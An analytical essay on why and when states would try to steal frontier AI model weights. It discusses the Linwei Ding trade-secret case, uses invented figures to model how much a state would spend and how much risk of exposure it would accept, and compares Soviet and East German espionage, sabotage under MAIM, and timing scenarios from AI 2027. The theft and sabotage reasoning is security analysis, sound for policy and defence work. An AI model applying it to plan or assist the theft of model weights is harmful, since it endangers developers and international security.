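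The best-documented case involving AI technology is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. The Justice Department alleged in its *Superseding Indictment* (2025) that he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The charges didn't involve model weights. The files would mostly have helped someone build and run large clusters of chips.

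The indictment also described his business plans. In June 2022, a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023, he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. That December he prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent programme, and a company memo listed government agencies and universities among its intended customers.

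In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, an FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all the espionage counts but left the theft counts in place.

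MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's reasons. He saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government". The thefts in the prosecutors' case were over by then. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria told prosecutors at a June hearing that they had never linked Ding's later plans to his earlier copying.

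On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

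Even if the government wins, the case won't show that Beijing directed the theft. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors need only show that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. In an earlier case, an appeals court held that the trial judge didn't have to tell jurors they needed proof of state-sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity.

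The case does show how a state could attract stolen technology without ordering anyone to steal it. A talent programme and the prospect of government contracts gave people a reason to bring useful knowledge to China, and Ding took the risk himself. It is unclear whether China gained anything. Ding's lawyer told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

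The theft didn't take much skill either. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of it in the ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Google didn't discover the uploads until late December 2023, 19 months after they began. An insider would find it harder to take a frontier model's weights, but a model that can do AI research would also sell for much more than documents about data centres.

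A company that deals with such an insider can face sanctions. On 19 October 2026, the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three linked firms. Prosecutors had alleged that a MiraclePlus affiliate received 7 per cent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without warning.

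### Mostly American evidence about China

Most of this evidence comes from American officials, courts and researchers, and most of it concerns China. China may well steal the most, but American investigators also look hardest for Chinese theft. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria told lawyers in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country. The shortage of public cases involving Russia, the Gulf states or American allies is therefore weak evidence that those countries haven't tried.

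American courts have also struggled to settle how far the Chinese state is involved. In July 2026, the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Unlike the companies around Ding, Pangang was owned by the Chinese state, but the case ended without a verdict on whether it had stolen anything.

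After the October sanctions, China's commerce ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term investment and independent innovation, and said it had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The ministry was answering an accusation, so its statement is little evidence of how seriously Chinese officials take the risk of American theft. The scale of American cyber operations gives them reason to take it seriously. If they expect the United States to steal any Chinese model that surpasses American ones, they may see stealing an American model as ordinary competition between intelligence services.

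## How much a state would spend

A state that wants a research-capable model can try to steal it with a standard operation or make the theft one of its few top priorities. On RAND's scale of attackers, a standard operation is OC4, with $10 million and 100 people, and a top-priority one is OC5, with up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people.

### What a top-priority operation uses up

Large states can easily afford a $1 billion operation. Spread over three years, it would cost about $330 million a year, or 9 per cent of the US Defense Department's 2020 budget for cyber operations, which RAND cites as at least $3.7 billion. RAND also cites remarks by the FBI's director which implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, so an operation using 1,000 people would need less than 1 per cent of them. North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so the same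 operation would take between 40 and 80 per cent of its cyber budget.

Stealing a frontier model would also take resources that are scarcer than money. RAND describes OC5 teams as specialists who tailor their research to a single target, and even the most advanced states rarely run such operations. A state would probably also use agents already in place, software flaws it has kept secret, and its leaders' attention. It can use a secret flaw against many targets, but only until one victim discovers the flaw and the software's maker fixes it. Leaders have to approve the risks and decide which agency gives up its best people. Committing these resources to the theft would also mean giving up intelligence the state could have gathered from other targets.

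### When the extra spending pays

Spending more on a theft is worthwhile as long as

added chance of success × value of the prize > added cost

Suppose a $10 million operation has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a model's weights and a $1 billion operation has a 40 per cent chance. These chances are invented. The extra $990 million buys 30 percentage points, so the larger operation is the better choice only if the weights are worth more than $990 million / 0.3 = $3.3 billion. If it also used up agents and software flaws that would have been worth $1 billion against other targets, the threshold would double to about $6.6 billion.

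The $10 million operation is worthwhile only if the stolen model is worth more than $100 million to the state. In the earlier illustration, an ordinary model was worth $40 million with a four-month lag, too little to justify even the $10 million operation unless the state already had the necessary tools and so paid less. To justify the larger operation, a model would need to be worth about 80 times as much.

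The threshold also depends on how well the developer guards the weights:

| Developer's defences | Chance with $10 million | Chance with $1 billion | Prize needed to justify the larger operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 95% | $6.6 billion |
| Moderate | 10% | 40% | $3.3 billion |
| Very strong | 1% | 5% | $24.8 billion |

A top-priority operation makes most sense against moderate defences, because a cheap attempt would probably succeed against weak ones and even $1 billion would do little to improve the odds against very strong ones.

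Attempts against the same developer are not independent, which limits what a state gains by repeating the cheaper operation. Five independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, would cost $50 million and have a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if the 10 per cent is the chance that the developer has left a gap a standard operation could find, repeating the operation adds little, and a failed attempt may alert the developer. The larger operation is worth its price only if it can succeed where the cheaper ones would all fail for the same reason.

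An OC5 operation can take years, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete in months, so the state would have to start paying for the operation before the model existed. In effect, it would be paying for access to a developer rather than to a particular model. If the state kept that access long enough to copy three successive models worth $1.1 billion each, the operation would meet the $3.3 billion threshold, just as stealing a single model worth $3.3 billion would.

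### What a month of progress might be worth

In the earlier example, a large power with half the leader's compute gained 5.2 months of ordinary progress from a stolen research model. For that gain to be worth $3.3 billion, the state would have to value each month at about $630 million.

American companies spend far more than that on AI. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026. The $3.3 billion threshold is less than two days of that spending.

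Chinese spending is harder to add up. According to Epoch AI's figures, China has gained about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. If spending followed the same ratio, and the four companies accounted for all American spending, China would spend about $100 billion a year, or $8 billion a month. This crude guess suggests that the threshold is also low by Chinese standards. But it is high for a single Chinese developer. A $1 billion operation might cost up to twice as much as all of DeepSeek's hardware.

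Capital spending is only a rough guide to the value of a month's progress. Data centres last for years and are used heavily for serving customers as well as for research. The four American companies also duplicate much of each other's work, so their combined $60 billion advances each of them by only a month. Companies pay for progress based on the revenue they expect from it, which an intelligence service wouldn't collect. A state might care more about its military position, which the companies' budgets don't reflect. If it can't buy enough advanced chips at any price, a month of progress might be worth more to it than the same month costs an American company.

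A second estimate comes from the chips that a theft saves. On the earlier figures, a theft that gains three months of progress saves 24 per cent of the chips needed for a given capability. A state that would otherwise spend about $14 billion on those chips would therefore save $3.3 billion. To save the same amount, a state would need to be planning to spend about $7.8 billion if the theft gained six months, or about $5 billion if it gained twelve. A national programme in China could plausibly spend this much on chips. A state with a small programme would have to value the model for some other reason.

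### Soviet atomic espionage

The best-known case of a state stealing a technology it badly wanted is the Soviet theft of atomic secrets. In July 1941, a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb could be built with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, and by October a Soviet agent had passed its report to Moscow. From late 1944, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, supplied a fairly detailed description of the plutonium bomb and data on plutonium, which Soviet scientists had no samples of. The historian David Holloway recounts this in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) and says that the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, used the American design.

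Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme run from six months to two years. In November 1950, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that Fuchs had sped up the bomb by one to two years, according to a newspaper report from the time (Papers Past, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who worked on the bomb, thought the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, while the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together. The Soviet crash programme took four years, so by these estimates espionage shortened it by 11 to 33 per cent.

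Soviet scientists and intelligence officers disagreed about who deserved credit for the bomb. According to History Today, some former intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that their information had made it possible. The scientists published the secret record in reply. They accepted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but pointed out that it left them many problems to solve. Both groups had reputations to defend. Holloway, whose view is closer to the scientists', thinks the Soviet Union had enough good physicists to build a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

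The Soviet case fits the spending rule only partly. The bomb clearly became more valuable to Stalin after Hiroshima, and in January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to spare no expense. But spies had already delivered the bomb's design by then. The project had perhaps 1,000 people at the time, and by 1951 more than 600,000 were working on it in some way. Most of the extra effort that Holloway describes went into mines, reactors and factories.

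Stolen model weights already work, whereas the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium before it could turn a stolen bomb design into a weapon. Atomic secrets were more like algorithmic insights than weights, so a stolen model might save more time than they did. Chips are more like the uranium, which also saved the Soviets time. Kurchatov estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor, about as much time as some estimates say Fuchs's spying saved on the bomb.

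In other ways, the comparison overstates the value of stealing weights. A bomb design stays useful for decades, unlike a stolen model, and a state that has tested one bomb can threaten its enemies with it. But a bomb design can't speed up research on the next one, so the Soviet case gives no evidence on whether gains from a stolen research model would compound.

### East German industrial espionage

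East Germany gives a better measure of what routine spying is worth, because its foreign intelligence service recorded the technical information it received. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to estimate how much spying on the West between 1970 and 1989 helped East German industry. It concludes that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower without the spying. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

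Glitz and Meyersson (2017), a working paper with the same title, describes the method in detail. The database held 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants. Glitz and Meyersson used keywords to assign the information to 16 industries, then tested whether an industry that received more of it caught up with its West German counterpart over the next three years, controlling for the industry's patents and how far behind it started. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in stolen information, which BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* puts at 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points.

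East Germany may have sent its spies to industries whose fortunes were about to change anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis in two ways. One used only the flow of information they would have expected from informants already active in 1970, and the other used the loss of information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the original analysis. The researchers also found no general link between East German spying and West Germany's productivity lead over 18 other countries, as one would expect if the spying helped only East Germany.

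The size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. The 2017 paper implies that East German productivity would have been about 6 per cent lower without espionage, less than half the published figure. In 2020 ITIF, a Washington think tank, cited 10.3 per cent from another version of the working paper.

The returns look very large on all of these estimates. ITIF reports that an €11 million programme produced €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. The 2017 paper's figures give a return of about 420 to 1, from benefits of 7.3 billion Deutsche marks in 1988 and an operational budget of roughly 17.5 million. East Germany's intelligence officials put the annual benefit in the late 1980s lower, at over 1.5 billion East German marks. That was about 340 million Deutsche marks at the unofficial exchange rate, or 20 times the budget. All these ratios leave out what East German industry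 spent on turning stolen designs into products, and Glitz and Meyersson warn that the cost figures are unreliable.

Even a return of 420 to 1 would not show that East Germany should have spent more, because the spending rule depends on what the next mark buys, and the average return is a poor guide to that. The median informant supplied only four items, while one at the embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items. Evaluators gave a rating of very valuable to only 2.8 per cent of the items they assessed. A budget a hundred times larger would probably not have bought a hundred times as many very valuable items.

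This concentration of value is a reason to spend heavily on a single target such as frontier weights, if the state knows which target matters. Glitz and Meyersson also found that stolen information helped most in the industries where East Germany was closest to catching up with West Germany, and had no clear effect in those where it was furthest behind. They attribute this to the skill needed to use what the spies brought back. This suggests that China's developers, who are a few months behind the frontier, could use a stolen model much better than developers in a country starting from nothing.

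Espionage also seems to have weakened East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, although this finding is statistically weaker than the one on productivity. In the 2017 paper's simulation, an East Germany without spies would have patented more, which would have offset about a quarter of the productivity it lost by not spying. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader. In electronics, the main target, West Germany's productivity lead widened from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989, and would have reached 562 per cent without espionage.

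Copied chip designs gave East German engineers less reason to invent their own. A stolen research model might instead increase the thief's own research, because researchers with a better AI assistant can test more of their ideas. But a government that expected to steal the next model too might cut the budget for training its own, and then depend on access it could lose.

The East German figures also come from a planned economy under a trade embargo, where companies had few legal ways to get Western technology. China faces an embargo on the best chips but can download open-weight models and query closed ones through resellers, so it should gain less from stealing an ordinary model than East Germany gained from stealing Western technology. China's situation would be more like East Germany's for a research model that its developer kept internal.

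### Why spending may lag behind the prize

The spending rule assumes that a state knows what frontier weights are worth and can shift resources to stealing them. A common objection is that bureaucracy and competing priorities limit what intelligence services spend on a target more than the target's value does. If so, the weights could become ten times as valuable without any service spending ten times as much to steal them.

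The Soviet record supports the objection. The British report of 1941 showed that a bomb was possible, but Soviet leaders did nothing with it at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence services, suspected that the report was a trap. In 1945, when the Americans were about to test a bomb, Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the project but still felt no urgency, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarises Holloway's book. Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues that the intelligence existed, so he presented ideas from it as his own.

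The same thing happened with the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing because he was preoccupied with the first atomic test. On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, and around 24 February Stalin signed decrees to start work on a Soviet one. Holloway's account suggests that what a rival did or announced in public moved Soviet leaders more than secret reports did. If the same holds for AI, a company's public announcement of how much its models speed up research may raise foreign spending more than a spy's report of the same thing.

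Redirecting agents takes time, even when leaders agree to do it. East Germany's informants mostly had specialised technical training and long careers in particular companies, so their handlers had to recruit new people to cover a new industry. The flow of information took until 1988 to more than double from its low point in 1979. Money and effort don't guarantee useful results. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* studies Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, and argues that the service wasted considerable time and resources in his case. Zatlin thinks the service was good at gathering observations but poor at working out what they meant. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says that the technology the Soviet Union stole often led to dead ends.

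The objection is a better reason to expect a delay in spending than to expect low spending in the long run. After Stalin committed to it, the Soviet atomic project grew from perhaps 1,000 people to more than 600,000 in about six years. A state might similarly underspend on stealing AI models for years, then suddenly raise the priority after an announcement or demonstration its leaders could not ignore. Much of the first increase would have to come from tools and staff moved from other targets, because newly recruited agents might need years to reach useful positions. A state that began recruiting while the models were still of modest value would therefore have an advantage over one that waited for proof of their value.

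Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* assumes a more gradual response. He starts with 0.5 per cent of the leading American developer's staff leaking secrets to China, which is roughly the share of the Manhattan Project's most important employees who were spies. He expects that share to peak at 1 per cent in 2026 and the number of people with access to important insights to double to about 2,000, so the number of compromised employees would rise from about five to about 20. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether the real number is close to this, but a fourfold rise seems a more realistic pace for recruitment than the hundredfold rise in budget between OC4 and OC5.

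### What outsiders could observe

Published budgets would probably reveal little about what a state spends on stealing models, because they rarely show which targets an intelligence service is pursuing. Moving 1,000 people to a new operation would also be hard to notice in a workforce of 175,000. Historians could measure East Germany's espionage programme only because its database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

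Preparations to use the stolen technology are harder to hide. The Soviet bomb needed uranium, and about 200,000 people mined it in Eastern Europe. In November 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said publicly that the deposits in Czechoslovakia and Germany were running down quickly. Similar signs for AI would be a closed state project that took researchers from several competing companies, or a large block of chips reserved for an unnamed user. China might also suddenly allow in the American chips it has been keeping out. Each sign would have an innocent explanation, since a government that wanted to develop its own frontier model would do the same things.

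Detected attempts are more direct evidence, but they are easy to misread. If prosecutors and security companies reported twice as many attempts against AI developers, the cause might be more spying or more people looking for it. A change in what spies tried to steal would be a better sign. Linwei Ding took files about chips and data centres from Google. If a series of later cases involved staff with access to weights or unreleased research models, while known attempts against other industries stayed level or fell, that would suggest that some state had given frontier AI a higher priority.

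## How much risk a state would accept, and when it would strike

A state that tries to steal a frontier model risks more than the money it spends on the operation. If the developer discovers the operation, it will close the gaps the state used, and the state will lose access it may have spent years building. The developer's government can jail the state's agents, expel its diplomats, impose sanctions and sabotage its AI projects. The two sides may then keep retaliating until the dispute becomes a military one.

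States caught hacking or stealing trade secrets have so far faced fairly mild consequences. The United States has mostly responded with sanctions on a few companies and people. But no government has publicly caught another with stolen frontier weights, so these cases may not predict how one would respond. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the American president answers the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

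### The exposure condition

A theft is worth attempting if

chance of success × value of the prize > cost + chance of exposure × damage from exposure

Suppose, using invented figures, that an operation costs $0.1 billion and has a 30 per cent chance of success, and that exposure would do $5 billion of damage. The highest chance of exposure the state should accept is (0.3 × prize − 0.1) / 5, where the prize is in billions of dollars.

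| Value of the prize | Expected gain | Highest acceptable chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.3 billion | 4% |
| $3 billion | $0.9 billion | 16% |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | 58% |
| $17 billion | $5.1 billion | 100% |
| $20 billion | $6 billion | 100%, with $0.9 billion to spare |

For each extra $1 billion a model is worth, a state would accept a chance of exposure six percentage points higher. An ordinary model worth $40 million wouldn't cover the cost of the operation. A model worth $20 billion would be worth stealing even if the state knew the victim would detect the theft.

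The only estimate of the chance of exposure comes from Dean, who asked ten participants in a security workshop in January 2025 how likely the US government was to find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Their average answer was 47 per cent. At that chance, the prize in the example would have to be worth more than about $8.2 billion. The chance of exposure over a longer period should be higher, since a government can also discover a theft after the first month.

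The damage figure is an average, and it may hide a small chance of disaster. If 95 per cent of exposures cost $1 billion and 5 per cent led to a confrontation costing $81 billion, the average would be $5 billion. Leaders who judged by past cases might notice only the $1 billion. They would then steal any prize worth more than $3.7 billion even if exposure were certain, when the true threshold was $17 billion.

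States also differ in what they have to lose. A Gulf state that has built its AI industry on American chips might put the damage from being caught at $50 billion. Even a $10 billion prize would then justify at most a 6 per cent chance of exposure. Russia has less to lose because it is already under heavy American sanctions.

### Fear of falling permanently behind

The value of stealing a model includes any losses the theft prevents, such as falling further behind a rival whose lead compounds. If a model's direct benefits are worth $3 billion and stealing it would also prevent $7 billion of losses, the state should value it at $10 billion and accept a 58 per cent chance of exposure instead of 16 per cent.

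The same fear can make exposure seem less damaging, because losing access to American chips matters less to a state that expects to lose it anyway. If this reduced the expected damage from $5 billion to $3 billion, the $10 billion prize would justify a 97 per cent chance of exposure.

Political scientists use similar reasoning to explain preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The rising state could try to avoid war by promising not to use its future strength against the other, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it is strong. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now.

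Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100 points, and each can now secure 50. One of them expects to hold only 20 after its rival's AI has advanced. If a war today would preserve its 50 points but inflict losses worth 15, it would end up with 35 rather than 20, so it would do better to fight. If it expected to keep 40 by waiting, it would do better to wait. Fighting is better only if the state expects to lose more than 15 points by waiting.

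Theft can be worthwhile when the expected fall is much smaller. If a theft would lose the state 2 points, including the risk of exposure, and has a 30 per cent chance of preserving the state's 50, it is worthwhile whenever the expected fall is more than 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7 points. So as a rival progresses, a state might have reason to steal the rival's model long before it has reason to go to war.

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* is the main study of preventive motives in AI. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). A working-paper version, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes AGI as advanced AI that can match or exceed humans. The study concludes that the absolute probability of war is low, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly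 on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

According to Import AI, a newsletter about AI research that quotes the study, the pressure to attack depends on how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well preventive measures would work, what the state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The pressure is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring rapid change, explosive growth, decisive military advantages, and a lasting lead for the first state to develop it. A state that believed this about research-capable models would have a strong motive to steal one. It would lose much less by stealing a model than by attacking, but theft may do less to solve the problem, because the rival keeps its model and chips.

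The finding about monopolies also suggests that theft becomes more dangerous for the thief as models improve. Stealing the leader's best model breaks its monopoly, so the leader may retaliate harder the more the model matters. Suppose the damage from exposure is $5 billion for a $3 billion prize and grows in proportion to the prize. The state should then accept a 16 per cent chance of exposure for a prize of $3 billion, 17 per cent for $10 billion and 18 per cent for $20 billion. The larger prize makes the theft much more profitable but barely changes the risk the state should accept. How much a model's research ability raises that risk limit therefore depends heavily on whether the victim would treat the theft as ordinary espionage or as a threat to its security.

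### Reasons to hold back

How quickly AI improves affects how urgently a state needs to act. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers a country that is permanently behind in AI and must choose between attacking its rival's AI programme and waiting. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the country has little reason to attack, since it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. The country has much more reason to attack if AI would suddenly give the rival a decisive advantage. Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to act first if it believes it has time to respond.

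AI research seems to be accelerating gradually so far, which favours waiting. But the example leaves out theft, an option between waiting and attacking. A country that thought an attack too dangerous and waiting too risky might choose theft even if progress were gradual.

Nuclear weapons give some followers another reason for restraint. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to enable a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Even a state with a huge economic and military advantage from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, China and Russia could fall far behind in AI without risking conquest. They could still lose wealth and influence, so they would have some reason to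 steal a model, but less reason to risk a war over it.

Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

Leaders also have good reason to doubt what they hear about AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. A summary reprinted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty might increase the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't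 tell how large or how close the danger is.

Doubt about the danger of a rival's lead probably deters states from war more than from theft. Suppose leaders see a one-in-five chance that the lead will cost them $50 billion, an expected loss of $10 billion. They wouldn't spend $30 billion on an attack that was sure to prevent the loss, though they would if they were certain the loss was coming. But a theft with a 30 per cent chance of preventing it would be worth $3 billion and cost only $0.1 billion plus the risk of exposure, so they could accept it despite their doubts.

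Mueller distinguishes three ways a potential victim can try to discourage an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish the attacker, and offering the attacker something better, such as greater transparency or shared technology. All three could also discourage theft. Punishment works poorly against covert operations because the victim has to know whom to punish. If a developer's government detects half of all thefts and can confidently identify the thief in half of those, a thief faces a one-in-four chance of punishment. The punishment would then have to be four times as severe to deter theft as much as certain punishment would.

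If the United States caught China stealing a frontier model, China would also risk losing talks on AI and any trade concessions that came with better relations. Axios reported that after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November.

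The dialogue may not restrain anyone much. The two governments agreed to it less than three weeks after American agencies issued their advisory on distillation, so the accusations in the advisory didn't prevent the talks, though a theft by an intelligence service would be more serious. The incident channel might help the two governments keep a dispute over a theft from escalating. That would make the world safer, but it would also reduce the worst damage a thief could expect to suffer.

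Both countries may also have an interest in keeping dangerous models from spreading. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theoretic study of the race, finds that shared risks such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Stealing a model creates another copy that could leak to terrorists or escape human control. In a mathematical model from RAND, each state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks of the technology. A government that took those risks seriously would value a stolen model less, though it might also fear leaving the technology entirely in a rival's hands.

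### Sabotage as an alternative

A state that fears a rival's lead can try to slow the rival down instead of catching up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage its project. A state that expects this has less reason to make the bid.

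The proposal mainly concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of the proposal, argues that whoever controlled such a system might gain a "strategic monopoly on power". A state that believed this would probably want to stop a rival from getting one first, even if it had no hope of doing so itself.

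Whether theft or sabotage helps a follower more depends on how much compute it has for running AI. Suppose the leader's progress multiplier is 3 and the follower's is 1, so the leader's lead grows by 12 months of ordinary progress over six months. In the earlier example, a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute for running AI gained about two months from a stolen model. Sabotage would narrow the gap by the same amount if it slowed the leader by 11 per cent. A thief with as much compute as the leader would gain 12 months, and sabotage would have to slow the leader by two thirds to match that.

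Sabotage should therefore appeal more to states with few chips, but they may be bad at it. Dean expected American sabotage to slow DeepCent's research by 40 per cent in December 2027, and Chinese sabotage to slow OpenBrain's by only 5 per cent, mainly because the American AI would be better at hacking. In the example, a 5 per cent slowdown would reduce the leader's progress over six months by 0.9 months, less than half of what the thief with few chips gains from the model.

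Workshop participants also thought that sabotage required a large advantage in AI hacking ability. Dean asked them to imagine that Chinese AI could do hacking tasks that took top human teams a day. On average, they thought American AI would have to handle tasks about 23 times as long for sabotage to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. If these estimates are roughly right, sabotage works better for keeping a lead than for closing one, so theft is relatively more attractive to a state that is behind.

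Theft and sabotage also carry different risks. Theft works best if the victim never finds out, so the state has to hide the stolen copy for months afterwards. A threat of sabotage deters only if the rival knows about it, and a state can use the threat to bargain without carrying it out. But sabotage does visible harm, so it invites more immediate retaliation. It also slows AI research overall, while theft speeds it up, so a government worried about losing control of AI might prefer sabotage.

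*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster and becoming more resilient, whatever course AI takes. Resilience could also reduce a trailing state's motive to steal, because a state confident that it could withstand a rival's AI-enabled attacks would have less to fear from falling behind.

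MAIM also depends on rivals recognising an aggressive bid for dominance. If research accelerates gradually, such a bid has no clear starting date, and states may disagree about when sabotage is justified. A follower that steals the leader's model and uses it for research could also appear to be bidding for dominance, and so become a target. In *AI 2027*, the American cyberattacks after the theft do no serious immediate damage, because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI compute to a site with hardened security and no external connections.

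### Steal now, or wait for a better model

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders must decide in mid-2026 whether to steal OpenBrain's Agent-1 or wait for a more advanced model. Their hackers think they can steal a model's weights with help from spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would detect the theft and tighten its security. If China waits, OpenBrain's defences may become too strong to breach.

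With only one attempt, and similar costs and risks of exposure, waiting pays if

later chance × later prize > present chance × present prize

Suppose a theft has a 50 per cent chance of success now, and the prize will later triple. Waiting is better if the later chance of success is more than a third of 50 per cent, or about 17 per cent. At 20 per cent, waiting has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times today's prize, compared with 0.5 for stealing now. At 15 per cent, the expected value of waiting is only 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, so stealing now is better.

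Waiting looks better on the scenario's figures. On the earlier estimates, stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would gain a state about 3 months of ordinary progress, and stealing Agent-2 a year later would gain it about 12. Because the later gain is four times as large, a state with a 50 per cent chance of stealing Agent-1 should wait unless it expects its chance of stealing Agent-2 to be below 12.5 per cent.

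China waits until February 2027. By then its spies inside OpenBrain know what Agent-2 can do, and its leaders order the theft once they recognise the model's importance. The American president has just added security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, but they come too late to stop it. Russia waited just as long and got nothing because, unlike China, it hadn't spent years getting people into the right places.

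The condition leaves out another advantage of waiting. The state learns more about which models speed up research, so it is less likely to waste its one attempt on a model that only looks impressive. But waiting also gives other thieves time to act, and if one were caught, the developer would probably tighten its security against everyone.

A state can apply the condition month by month. If the prize grows by 12 per cent a month, the state should keep waiting as long as its chance of success falls by less than about 11 per cent a month. It could end up waiting a very long time. Dean expected OpenBrain's defences to have a 95 per cent chance of stopping a top-priority theft by December 2027, leaving a thief with a 5 per cent chance. But he also expected OpenBrain's progress multiplier to rise from 2 to 1,000 over the preceding year. If the prize grew anywhere near that fast, then under this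 condition China should keep waiting even as theft became almost impossible.

Waiting would be a mistake if the leader's advantage became decisive in the meantime. A stolen model is useful only if the thief still has time to run it and benefit from the research. A state that feared being too late would therefore strike earlier than the condition implies. It might also strike early if it learned that a developer was about to upgrade its security, because the upgrade would suddenly reduce its chance of success.

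### Whether to steal again

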